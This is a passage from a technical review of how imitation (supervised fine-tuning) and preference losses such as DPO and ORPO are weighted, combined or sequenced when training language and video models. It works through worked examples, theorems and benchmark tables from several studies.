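Suppose the developer caps the imitation loss at 0.64 in the two-response example, which keeps the probability of A at 0.55 or higher. Enforcing this cap requires a weight of 1 on the imitation loss at $\beta = 1$, but only 0.08 at $\beta = 0.1$. If labelers had favored A 60% of the time instead of 30%, the required weight at $\beta = 1$ would be zero, since the comparisons alone would satisfy the cap. The cap therefore has a stable meaning, while the weight that enforces it depends on the scale of the preference term and on the data.

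The constraint interpretation fits best when the trainer chooses a limit $c$ on the imitation loss, then raises $\lambda$ while the loss is above $c$ and lowers $\lambda$ while it is below. A trainer who fixes $\lambda$ in advance does not control what limit results. Ouyang and colleagues came closer to a constraint when they looked for values of $\gamma$ that reversed the drops on two benchmarks with little loss of reward.

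Constraints can also select policies that weighted sums cannot. If the developer in the three-policy example required an imitation loss of at most 0.7, two policies would qualify, and the compromise would have the lower preference loss. No fixed multiplier would select the compromise, so the developer would have to enforce the limit another way.

The multiplier can differ between examples. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives each preference pair its own multiplier in a constrained version of the reward objective. Adding these up gives each response a coefficient on its log-probability, positive if the response is mostly chosen and negative if it is mostly rejected. At the optimum, a coefficient $\tilde\mu$ acts like a reward bonus of $\tilde\mu/\pi(y \mid x)$. A coefficient of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the reward of a response with probability 0.1, but 10 if the probability is 0.001.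 A single mixing weight applies the same multiplier to every pair, including pairs that would have met their constraint without it.

*C2-DPO* (2025) starts from a hard constraint on the log-probabilities of both responses, then replaces it with a penalty multiplied by $\lambda$. The penalty discourages large implicit rewards of the same sign for the two responses, as happens when both become much less likely. The chosen response can still become less likely if the preference term outweighs the penalty.

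The bilevel method of Jian and colleagues makes supervised fine-tuning the inner problem. Taken to its limit, it would set $c$ to the lowest achievable imitation loss. In the two-response example, that fixes A at 0.80, and the comparisons have no effect. The Lagrange multiplier on the imitation constraint also becomes infinite, because the imitation loss is flat at its minimum. Giving demonstrations strict priority makes sense only if several good policies fit them equally well.

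### The reliability of each kind of evidence

A third interpretation is that the weight reflects how much evidence a comparison provides relative to a demonstration. Suppose demonstrators and labelers act on the same hidden reward. A demonstrator gives a response with the probability that the ideal policy assigns to it, and a labeler chooses between two responses in proportion to those probabilities. Both losses are then negative log-likelihoods under one model, and minimizing their sum over all observations gives the maximum-likelihood estimate. Each demonstration and each comparison has a weight of 1 in this sum, so dataset sizes alone determine the balance between the two losses. Any other weight treats a comparison as worth more or less than a demonstration.

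Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, build a training method on this idea. They call it Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), and they first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*. It has two levels:

$$\max_\theta\; w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

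Here $R_\theta$ is a reward model, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $L_1$ is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and $L_2$ is the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the comparisons. The coefficient $w_1$ multiplies the demonstration term. Ordinary reward modeling learns only from comparisons, but in AIHF the demonstrations also train the reward model, because the reward determines the policy that has to explain them. At $\beta = 1$, their contribution to the gradient is

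$$\nabla_\theta L_1 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

This raises the reward of demonstrated responses and lowers the reward of the model's own responses until the reward model can no longer separate the two sets. For other values of $\beta$, differentiating the optimal policy introduces a factor of $1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the demonstrations more influence here.

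Training alternates between the two levels. In each round, a reinforcement learning step improves the policy under the current reward. The trainer then draws a demonstration, a response from the new policy and a comparison, and uses all three to update the reward model. Setting $w_1$ to zero gives ordinary reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning. If the policy instead no longer has to be optimal for a separate reward, the method becomes DPO plus an imitation loss, which Li and colleagues call Direct AIHF.

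They use their own two-response example to argue for pooling the data. The two responses are equally good, and 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, but by chance the first response wins 6 of 10 comparisons. Pooling gives the first response a probability of $56/110 \approx 0.51$, while the usual sequence of SFT and reinforcement learning gives 0.60, because the second stage gives the ten comparisons full weight. The 0.60 assumes $\beta = 1$, though, and a developer who fitted the reward first and then set $\beta$ to 10 would also get 0.51. The case for pooling is stronger when 10 demonstrations split 6 to 4 and 100 comparisons split evenly, because the reward difference is then zero and the sequence gives 0.60 for every value of $\beta$.

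With more than two responses, the pooled estimate is no longer a fixed average. It satisfies

$$\pi_i = \frac{n_i + \sum_{j} W_{ij}}{N + \sum_{j} \dfrac{C_{ij}}{\pi_i + \pi_j}},$$

where $n_i$ of the $N$ demonstrations show response $i$, and response $i$ won $W_{ij}$ of its $C_{ij}$ comparisons with $j$. A comparison between two responses that together have a probability of 0.1 counts like ten draws from the full set, of which only one landed on the pair. The weight of the comparisons thus depends on which responses people compared as well as on how many comparisons they made.

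To test AIHF, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on HH-RLHF and scored the answers with a separate public reward model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, and measured its average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Training | 1B: 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 1B: 10,000 of each | 7B: benchmark average (%) |
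|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.19 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 0.71 | 0.90 | |
| DPO with imitation | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.29 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.75 |

In the small models, AIHF led by far more than the variation between runs. When the number of comparisons doubled, the PPO baseline improved much more than AIHF did, as expected if the demonstrations had already supplied some of the evidence that the extra comparisons added. But the demonstrations were responses that had won comparisons in the same preference dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how AIHF handles demonstrations and comparisons that favor different behavior. AIHF also beat the sequential baseline in simulated robot control, where the demonstrations came from better policies than the comparisons did.

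At 7 billion parameters, the full method scored about half a point higher than DPO with imitation. Li and colleagues lacked the hardware for PPO at this scale, so they used an online form of DPO for the policy step. The 1.1-point gain of DPO with imitation over DPO comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where the score rose from 53.2% to 60.0%, because gains and losses on the other five benchmarks nearly cancel out.

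The clearest evidence that demonstrations improved the reward model comes from RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank known good answers above bad ones. The average score rose from 71.2% with comparisons alone to 72.6% with AIHF. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, while the scores for chat and safety changed by about a percentage point or less.

### Weights without a statistical reading

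Li and colleagues describe $w_1$ as reflecting the relative size of the two datasets. If each loss is an average over its own dataset, maximum likelihood would set $w_1$ to about 208,000/61,000, or 3.4. For DPO with imitation they tried three values:

| Weight on demonstrations | Benchmark average (%) | TruthfulQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.46 | 57.6 | 36.6 |
| 0.001 | 63.80 | 58.7 | 36.8 |
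| 0.0001 | 64.28 | 60.0 | 39.8 |

The best weight was the smallest nonzero one tested, about 34,000 times smaller than the statistical argument implies. The starting model had already trained on UltraChat, so the demonstrations had shaped both the initial policy and the reference, and the small weight doesn't show that a demonstration carries almost no information. Oddly, a weight of 0.0001 helped more than 0.01, but a weight of zero, which is plain DPO, did worse than every nonzero weight. Either the best weight is extremely small or something else differed between the DPO baseline and the other runs.

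A mixing weight has a statistical interpretation only when both terms are log-likelihoods of separate observations under a shared model. PPO-ptx doesn't meet this condition because expected reward is not the likelihood of any data. Averaging over a response's $T$ tokens also rules out the interpretation. It raises the response's likelihood to the power $1/T$, as if each token in a 200-token demonstration were 200 times less reliable than a one-token answer. Imitating the chosen response fails the condition too, because both terms then use the same preference judgment.

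DPO's $\beta$ fits the statistical model only as an assumption about how consistently labelers choose. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the ideal policy gives A 80% of the time, labelers would prefer A only 53% of the time under this assumption. Near even odds, a comparison then provides $\beta^2$ times as much information about the log-odds of A as a demonstration does, or 1%. Developers usually choose $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from the reference, not by measuring labelers' consistency.

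Even with a proper likelihood, a smaller weight corrects only some kinds of unreliability. Using one is reasonable if 100 comparisons came from ten people who each repeated the same habit, since those data contain less evidence than 100 independent comparisons would. But a smaller weight doesn't correct bias. If the true preference for A is 30% and labelers answer wrongly 20% of the time, A will win 38% of the comparisons. Lowering their weight reduces the influence of the 38% figure but doesn't turn it back into 30%. The likelihood has to include the error rate to make that correction.

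The shared model may also be wrong. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons in the original example, the gap between 80% and 30% is about eight standard errors, too large to be chance. Pooling gives 55%, which describes neither group. Choosing a weight then means deciding whose behavior the trained model should follow, which can't be settled on statistical grounds, even with more data.

### The 2026 coefficient sweep

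In 2026 Yuan and colleagues varied the weight in a baseline for their own method, HyPO. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraChat, then trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback with the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times an imitation loss on the chosen responses. They tried $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The best result on AlpacaEval 2.0 came from 0.03, the only value for which they report scores.

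| Training | Length-corrected win rate (%) | Uncorrected win rate (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with imitation, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The imitation term raised the length-corrected rate by 1.8 points and left the uncorrected rate unchanged. If the standard errors are about 0.8 points, as in the RainbowPO experiments on this benchmark, the gain is less than two standard errors of the difference. It is also the best of five attempts, selected using the same benchmark that measured it.

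Yuan and colleagues stopped at 0.5 because at that weight the two weighted losses were about equal at the start of training, and they wanted imitation to be a regularizer, not the main signal. But equal losses don't imply equal gradients. DPO's loss starts at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ whatever the value of $\beta$, while its initial gradient is proportional to $\beta$.

The same fact helps reconstruct the scale of the imitation term. If half of the imitation loss was about 0.69, the whole loss was about 1.4. That is plausible as an average per token but not as a sum over a chat response, because the model would have to give the entire text a probability of about 25%. The code therefore almost certainly averaged over tokens, although the published formula sums over them. If the sweep used $\beta = 0.01$, like the DPO run with the same agreement rate, the imitation pull on a 200-token chosen response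 started at half the strength of DPO's for $\lambda = 0.5$ and at 3% for $\lambda = 0.03$. Someone who used $\lambda = 0.03$ in code that sums over tokens would start with an imitation pull six times as strong as DPO's.

The optimum at 0.03 can't measure how much people value demonstrations, because the term that $\lambda$ multiplied trained the model to imitate responses that had won comparisons, not demonstrations. The UltraChat demonstrations affected the model earlier, through the starting model and the reference policy. The weights were also compared by a GPT-4 judge's preference on 805 prompts, which doesn't test whether the model keeps a demonstrated format, retains an old skill or solves problems correctly. Other criteria can favor other weights. For example, Hong and colleagues found that a larger weight on ORPO's preference term helped roleplay but hurt mathematics.

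The two loss terms may not conflict at the optimum. With one labeled pair per prompt, as in the earlier example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, a sufficiently flexible model would end up always giving the chosen response at any positive $\lambda$. The value of $\lambda$ matters because the network is limited and training stops after one pass. So 0.03 worked best for that model, learning rate, training length and judge, and changing any of them could change the best value.

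## Training together, alternately or in sequence

A mixing weight sets the balance between two losses only if both are present throughout training. When a developer trains on demonstrations first and comparisons afterward, the balance depends on the order of the stages and on each stage's length and learning rate. Two studies have compared joint and sequential training directly, with opposite results. In one, joint training raised win rates by about 19 to 31 percentage points; in the other, moving ORPO's imitation term into its own stage raised them by about 9 points.

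### A lower bound for sequential training

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, judge a model by the weighted loss

$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the preference term, which the last section called $w$. They prove that sequential training can fall short of the minimum weighted loss. For some datasets, and for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, running DPO for $T$ steps and then imitation for another $T$ leaves the loss at least a constant above that minimum, however large $T$ becomes.

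The proof constructs an example with one comparison, one demonstration and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The comparison and the demonstration concern different prompts, each with two possible answers. With $\beta = 1$, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\theta/2 + 5}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\theta/2}\right).$$

The DPO loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the imitation loss falls as $\theta$ increases. With equal weights, their sum is smallest at $\theta = -5$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, and a long enough DPO stage lowers $\theta$ to $-10$ or below. Imitation then raises it again. Fernando and colleagues show that an equally long imitation stage always ends at zero or higher, where the weighted loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum. (The text puts the reference policy at $\theta = -5$, while the formulas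 correspond to $-10$, but the argument works with either value.)

The demonstration and the comparison are consistent with each other, since they involve different prompts. The gradients of the two losses still conflict because the model has only one parameter for both prompts. A second parameter could let the model satisfy both losses.

### What "there exist" proves

One example is enough to refute the claim that sequential training always finds the best trade-off if run long enough. It doesn't show how often sequential training misses that trade-off on real datasets, or how large the loss would be in a network with billions of parameters.

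The example also depends on the two stages being equally long. As the imitation stage moves $\theta$ from $-10$ to zero, it passes through $\theta = -5$, the best compromise at equal weights. Stopping there would leave no gap. With many parameters, the path need not pass through the best compromise, so stopping early may narrow the gap without closing it.

The theorem covers DPO followed by imitation, which can happen when someone fine-tunes a released chat model on new data. The usual order is the reverse. In the same example, suppose imitation first raises $\theta$ from 0 to 10 and the resulting model becomes the reference policy. The DPO loss is then $\log(1 + e^{(\theta - 10)/2})$. Its gradient steps exactly mirror those of the imitation stage, so an equally long DPO stage with the same step sizes brings $\theta$ back to zero.

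| Point in training | $\theta$ | Imitation loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 10 | 0.007 | 0.69 |
| Halfway back | 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After an equally long DPO stage | 0 | 0.69 | 0.007 |

The full sequence undoes everything the model learned from the demonstration, although both losses were near zero at a halfway point. If the steps are small, DPO reaches that point after about 9% of its stage, because its gradient is largest at the start. The length and learning rate of the second stage therefore affect the balance between the two losses, much as a mixing weight does in joint training.

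### Choosing one loss at each step

Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that keep both losses in play but compute the gradient of only one at a time. ALRIGHT makes the choice at random. At each step it trains on comparisons with probability $\lambda$ and on demonstrations otherwise, so the expected update is

$$-\alpha\left[\lambda \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\lambda) \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}\right],$$

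where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. On average this is a step on the mixed loss, with some added noise from the random choice. If the learning rate shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, the distance from the best weighted loss shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. Unlike the lower bound, this result holds for every dataset, but only in a simplified model where each response's score is linear in the parameters. Both losses are then convex, which they aren't in a full neural network.

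MAXRIGHT chooses the loss that is doing worse. It first needs the lowest value that each loss reaches when trained alone, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^*$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}^*$. At each step, it compares the two weighted excess losses on a fresh batch,

$$\lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^*\right) \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\lambda)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}^*\right),$$

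and takes a gradient step on whichever is larger. If training can balance them, it settles where they are equal. With $\lambda = 0.75$, for example, the excess DPO loss would be a third of the excess imitation loss.

MAXRIGHT is designed to minimize the larger weighted excess rather than the sum, which the mixed loss minimizes, so it can favor compromises that are not optimal for any weighted sum. In the earlier example of three policies, the compromise had an excess of 0.6 on both losses, while each of the others had 0 on one and 1 on the other. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the compromise's larger weighted excess is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the others.

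Evaluating both losses at every step is slow, so the practical version does it only every $k$ steps. Between those evaluations, it updates the excess only for the loss it is training and keeps the old value for the other. Fernando and colleagues used $k = 10$ in their main runs. With $k = 1000$, the model swung between the two objectives, much as it does in a sequence with many short stages.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

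The main experiment used two unrelated datasets. The demonstrations were 24,000 answers by GPT-4 to general instructions, and the comparisons were 6,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. The sequential runs did SFT and then DPO, for four passes over the data in total. Each column of the table pairs a value of $\lambda$ with a comparable division of those passes. A GPT-4 judge measured how often a model's answer beat the chosen response on held-out HH-RLHF prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

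| Measure | Training | λ = 0.25, or 3 SFT passes and 1 DPO | λ = 0.5, or 2 and 2 | λ = 0.75, or 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | Sequential | 57.19 | 65.62 | 59.38 |
| | Mixed loss | 81.88 | 84.22 | 88.42 |
| | ALRIGHT | 88.28 | 85.78 | 87.34 |
| | MAXRIGHT | 86.56 | 86.09 | 83.75 |
| MMLU (%) | Sequential | 73.18 | 72.80 | 72.68 |
| | Mixed loss | 73.45 | 73.40 | 72.29 |
| | ALRIGHT | 74.66 | 72.65 | 75.50 |
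| | MAXRIGHT | 72.35 | 73.42 | 74.24 |

Every joint method beat sequential training by at least 18 points on win rate. Nearly all the win rates are multiples of 1/640, which suggests about 640 prompts and a standard error of 2 points or less. Sampling error therefore can't explain a gap this large. The MMLU scores are much closer. Joint training did worse than sequential training in three of nine cases, and ALRIGHT's scores show no clear trend as $\lambda$ changes. Without repeated runs, the MMLU results give little reason to prefer any method.

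The win rates are surprising at first because the sequential models trained on HH-RLHF comparisons last. In a smaller experiment with Pythia-1B, the final stage had the stronger effect, as expected. When DPO came last, the sequence reached a lower DPO loss than the joint methods but a higher imitation loss. The models were biased toward the demonstrations when imitation came last, even after five times as many passes of DPO.

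A likely explanation is that the judge rewarded what the model had learned from the demonstrations. The opposing answers came from HH-RLHF, whose replies are often brief and chatty, while the demonstrations were full answers written by GPT-4. A model that kept GPT-4's style through preference training would probably do well with a GPT-4 judge. If so, the result is good evidence that forgetting demonstrations can hurt performance, but weaker evidence that joint training learns preferences better.

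The setup also put sequential training at a disadvantage. Joint runs could stop once they reached a target based on earlier training runs, but sequential runs had no stopping rule. As the one-parameter example shows, stopping the second stage early can recover much of what sequential training loses. Fernando and colleagues also used the same learning rate, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, for both stages. They trained only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a frozen model, so the size of the effect may differ when training updates all the parameters.

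### The cost of mixing

Mixing the losses took up to 58% more time than the corresponding sequential run on Llama-3-8B and up to 53% more on Pythia-1B. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little time, and some of their runs were faster than sequential training.

Much of the extra time probably went to processing extra data. At the batch sizes used for Llama, one pass over either dataset took 1,500 batches, so a four-pass sequence processes 6,000. If each mixed step uses one batch of demonstrations and one of comparisons, four passes of mixed training process 12,000, unless the stopping rule ends the run early. ALRIGHT processes one batch per step, like the sequence, and still matched the mixed loss on win rate, so the additional data can't account for the advantage of joint training.

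Combining the losses also takes more memory, because a straightforward implementation keeps the intermediate results for both until it has computed the combined gradient. Alternating between the losses avoids this. Computing the two gradients one after the other and adding them before the update would too, though this would take longer. The extra memory isn't needed when the imitation term uses the chosen response, since DPO already computes that response's log-probability.

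Joint training still required a supervised stage, because DPO needs a reference policy. Fernando and colleagues made one by fine-tuning Llama on the demonstrations for four passes. MAXRIGHT also needs two more runs to find the lowest value of each loss, but a developer can reuse those values for every $\lambda$.

### Moving ORPO's imitation term to a first stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues present the opposing evidence in their ICML 2026 study of direct preference losses. They split the single stage of ORPO and ASFT in two, first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and then training on the preference term alone.

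They trained Llama 3.1 8B only on UltraFeedback, so both versions learned from the same pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. "With imitation" means the final stage kept the explicit imitation term.

| First stage | Final stage | AlpacaEval, length-corrected (%) | AlpacaEval, uncorrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Imitation alone | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
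| None | ORPO with imitation | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| None | ASFT with imitation | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO with imitation | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT | ASFT with imitation | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT | ASFT, preference term only | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

Running supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization as separate stages raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's. ASFT gained only about 2 points. Standard errors were below 1 point, so ORPO's gain is clearly larger than the noise.

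Adding a first stage of SFT did not help by itself, however. When Gorbatovski and colleagues kept the imitation term in the second stage, ORPO scored 13.4%, slightly below the single-stage version. The score improved only when they also removed that term. By the second stage, the model had already trained on the chosen responses, and the imitation term kept training it toward the same text. Removing the term doesn't remove imitation entirely, because ORPO's preference term also encourages the chosen response, as derived earlier.

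Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the single-stage versions more heavily, searching 24 combinations of three learning rates, four weights on the preference term, and either one or two passes. The two-stage versions had one pass of SFT at a fixed learning rate, then one pass of preference training at the best of three learning rates. The two-stage versions performed better with less tuning and about the same total number of passes.

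Still, the search may have missed the best single-stage settings. The best weight on the preference term was 1.0, the largest tested, so a higher weight might have worked better. Two passes may also be too few, since Hong and colleagues trained their small ORPO models for ten.

Training in sequence also lets each loss have its own learning rate. The best rate was $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for single-stage ORPO and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, twenty times lower, for the separate preference stage. A developer who trains both terms together has to use the same rate for learning to answer requests and for the finer preference adjustment. But a low rate isn't sufficient. The SFT-initialized version that kept the imitation term used $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and still did badly.

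### Adding a temperature

Unlike DPO, the original ORPO and ASFT losses have no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log-odds inside the sigmoid. For ORPO, the preference term becomes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \text{OR}\right), \qquad \text{with gradient} \quad -\beta\, \sigma\left(-\beta \log \text{OR}\right) \nabla_\theta \log \text{OR}.$$

At $\beta = 1$ this is the original term. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the first factor but makes the second shrink more slowly as the odds ratio grows. As the log odds ratio rises from 0 to 4, the second factor falls from 0.5 to 0.018 at $\beta = 1$, but only to 0.12 at $\beta = 0.5$. So $\beta$ changes how long training keeps increasing the odds ratio on pairs the model already ranks correctly, which a mixing weight can't do.

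With UltraChat demonstrations in the first stage, tuning $\beta$ in the two-stage setup added 3.5 points to ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval and 8.3 points to ASFT's. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. The best $\beta$ for ASFT on the summaries was 0.001, which suggests that the original loss was badly scaled for that task. These gains came on top of those from switching to two stages. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not tune $\beta$ for single-stage training, so some of the single-stage versions' weakness could come from the lack of a tuned $\beta$.

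Giving every method a separate SFT stage and its own tuned $\beta$ removed most of the differences between DPO and ORPO. On Arena-Hard with the 8-billion-parameter model, SFT alone scored 2.6%, ASFT 13.5%, DPO 19.0% and ORPO 20.9%. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute ASFT's lower score to its pointwise loss, which scores each response separately instead of comparing the two. All four pairwise losses they tested beat all four pointwise ones on that model, which would happen with probability 1 in 70 if the labels were random. They argue that pointwise losses use a model's capacity to shift the scores of all the responses to a prompt, even after the model has learned to rank them. Results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed, which fits their view that the distinction matters most for tasks of intermediate difficulty.

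### How much supervised data the first stage needs

Gorbatovski and colleagues then varied the amount of data in the first stage, fine-tuning the pretrained Llama model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (2,079 to 207,865 conversations) before applying each preference loss. With 5–10% of the data, most methods reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval score they had with all of it. The methods did much worse without any SFT. With less than 5% of the data, performance dropped less for DPO and IPO than for losses without a reference policy.

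In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues distinguish between making useful behavior reachable and reshaping behavior that a model can already produce. Ten or twenty thousand conversations may be enough to teach a pretrained model what an answer looks like, and comparisons can then be used to select among its answers.

But the 95% measures a GPT-4 judge's preference, not how much the model retained of what the demonstrations taught. Someone who needs a particular format, a set of facts or a rare skill from the other 90% of the data would have to test for it separately. The developers also chose each loss's settings using the full SFT dataset, so training on the smaller datasets might work slightly better with settings tuned for them.

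### Why both studies can be right

In the experiments by Fernando and colleagues, the preference comparisons included none of the GPT-4 answers used as demonstrations. After the SFT stage, the model no longer trained on those answers, and DPO could erase what it had learned from them. Including the imitation loss throughout kept the model training on them.

The experiment that split ORPO into two stages used the chosen responses from the comparisons as its imitation data. The second stage still trained the model to favor those responses, so dropping the imitation term discarded no data. Keeping the term kept training the model to reproduce each chosen response in full, when all it had left to learn from the data was how that response differed from the rejected one.

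The studies also measured different things. The first measured one loss on demonstrations and another on comparisons, and used a judge that probably favored responses like the demonstrations. The second measured only judged preference, so it couldn't have detected whether a model lost a demonstrated skill that the judge didn't reward. The studies also differed in the strength of the preference stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of about 12 between SFT and the preference stage, while Fernando and colleagues kept it constant.

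An imitation term during preference training is therefore reasonable when the model must not forget a separate set of demonstrations. When the imitation data are the chosen responses, a short SFT stage followed by preference training is the stronger default, perhaps with a small imitation weight if likelihood displacement appears. Neither study compared both schedules on both kinds of data with the same loss and equal tuning, which would settle the matter.

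Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization on the same pairs is still common. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of how to spend a fixed data budget, fine-tunes a model on the chosen responses and then runs DPO on the same pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference policy.

### A small-model test of the sequence

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested when to introduce DPO while training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The demonstrations were about 283,000 labeled question pairs, and each comparison paired the correct label, as the preferred answer, with the incorrect one.

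| Training | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 |
| DPO only | 89.46 |
| 3 passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 |
| 9 passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 |

The spread is under 0.6 points, and each figure comes from a single run. Close results would be expected because the two losses are mathematically similar. With only two labels, let $s$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct one. The imitation loss is $-\log \sigma(s)$, and the preference loss, which Feng and Yang write without a reference policy, is $-\log \sigma(\beta s)$. The two are identical at $\beta = 1$. Their runs used $\beta = 0.2$, which changes the relative weight of easy and hard examples in training but adds no information.

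Feng and Yang also trained the model to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, with the real continuation as the chosen response and the model's own as the rejected one. DPO improved a measure of character overlap with the original by at most 0.28 points, which is about the standard deviation between random seeds. There were at most 325 comparisons from 97 or fewer sonnets, so this result is weak evidence about preference training on larger datasets. The experiments help show whether a second stage adds anything, but they didn't include a mixed loss, so they can't show whether joint training could replace that stage.

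The choice between adapters and full fine-tuning mattered more than the choice of loss. On the Quora task, SFT reached 87.70% with LoRA and 89.87% with full fine-tuning. This is a reason to compare the two larger studies cautiously, since only Fernando and colleagues are known to have used adapters.

### Weights that respond to training

Some methods avoid the choice between a fixed mixture and a strict sequence by letting the imitation term respond to the state of training. The bilevel method of Jian and colleagues is one, although its mixing weight $\lambda$, here on the imitation term, stays fixed. It penalizes only the excess imitation loss:

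$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta, \phi) - \min_{\phi'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta, \phi')\right) + \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\theta, \phi).$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the main network's parameters, $\theta$ denotes a set of LoRA adapters, and the last term is the gradient penalty described earlier. Before each update, the trainer copies $\phi$ and takes $K$ SFT steps on the copy to estimate the minimum.

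The minimum doesn't depend on the current $\phi$, so apart from the gradient penalty, the main network receives the same gradient as in an ordinary mixed loss. The adapters' imitation gradient, however, is the usual one minus the gradient at the estimated minimum, so it shrinks as the main network approaches its best imitation loss. This leaves the adapters freer to learn preferences, but every update requires $K$ extra supervised steps.

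On GSM8K, the method did better than the plain sequence with both models.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3 | 5.1 |
| SFT | 44.3 | 50.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| SFT, then bilevel method | 49.3 | 54.4 |

DPO erased all of Qwen's gain from SFT, the kind of forgetting Fernando and colleagues describe. The bilevel method avoided this forgetting, but it also started from an SFT model, so it improved the second stage without replacing the first. It also received more supervised training than DPO did. The table can't show whether the nested structure is needed or a simple imitation term would have worked as well.

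A method for video generation adjusts the weight itself. In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained 14-billion-parameter models that turn an image or a text prompt into a short video. Such models don't give a video an explicit probability, so the loss uses prediction error instead, treating lower error as higher probability. The chosen video was always real and the rejected one was generated by the model, so every chosen video was also a demonstration.

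With DPO alone, the prediction errors on real and generated videos rose together, and the output eventually collapsed into grid-like blurs. Du and colleagues added an imitation term whose weight equals DPO's current coefficient. In the notation used for language models, that coefficient is $\beta u$, where $u$ shrinks as the margin grows. Setting $\lambda = \beta u$ gives an update along

$$2\beta u\, g_w - \beta u\, g_l.$$

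The pull toward the chosen response is then always twice the push away from the rejected one. A small step raises the chosen response's log-probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l < 2\|g_w\|^2$, whereas for DPO alone the bound is $\|g_w\|^2$. With a fixed $\lambda$, imitation comes to dominate as DPO's gradient fades. With the moving weight, by contrast, imitation fades too, so it can't anchor the model once the margin is very large. This problem didn't arise in these runs, where DPO's coefficient only fell from about 125 to 90.

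Du and colleagues compared four moving weights with five fixed ones. The results leveled off once the weight, fixed or moving, reached DPO's coefficient. The moving weight is therefore mainly convenient, because it sets a sensible scale without a new search for every task.

People compared the resulting videos on 495 test cases about human activity. They preferred the combined loss to SFT in 258 cases and SFT in 142. Against DPO, the counts were 262 and 129. SFT alone also tended to produce nearly static videos, which the combined loss avoided. But Du and colleagues did not test SFT followed by DPO, so the experiment supports combining the two methods but does not show that they have to be applied together.

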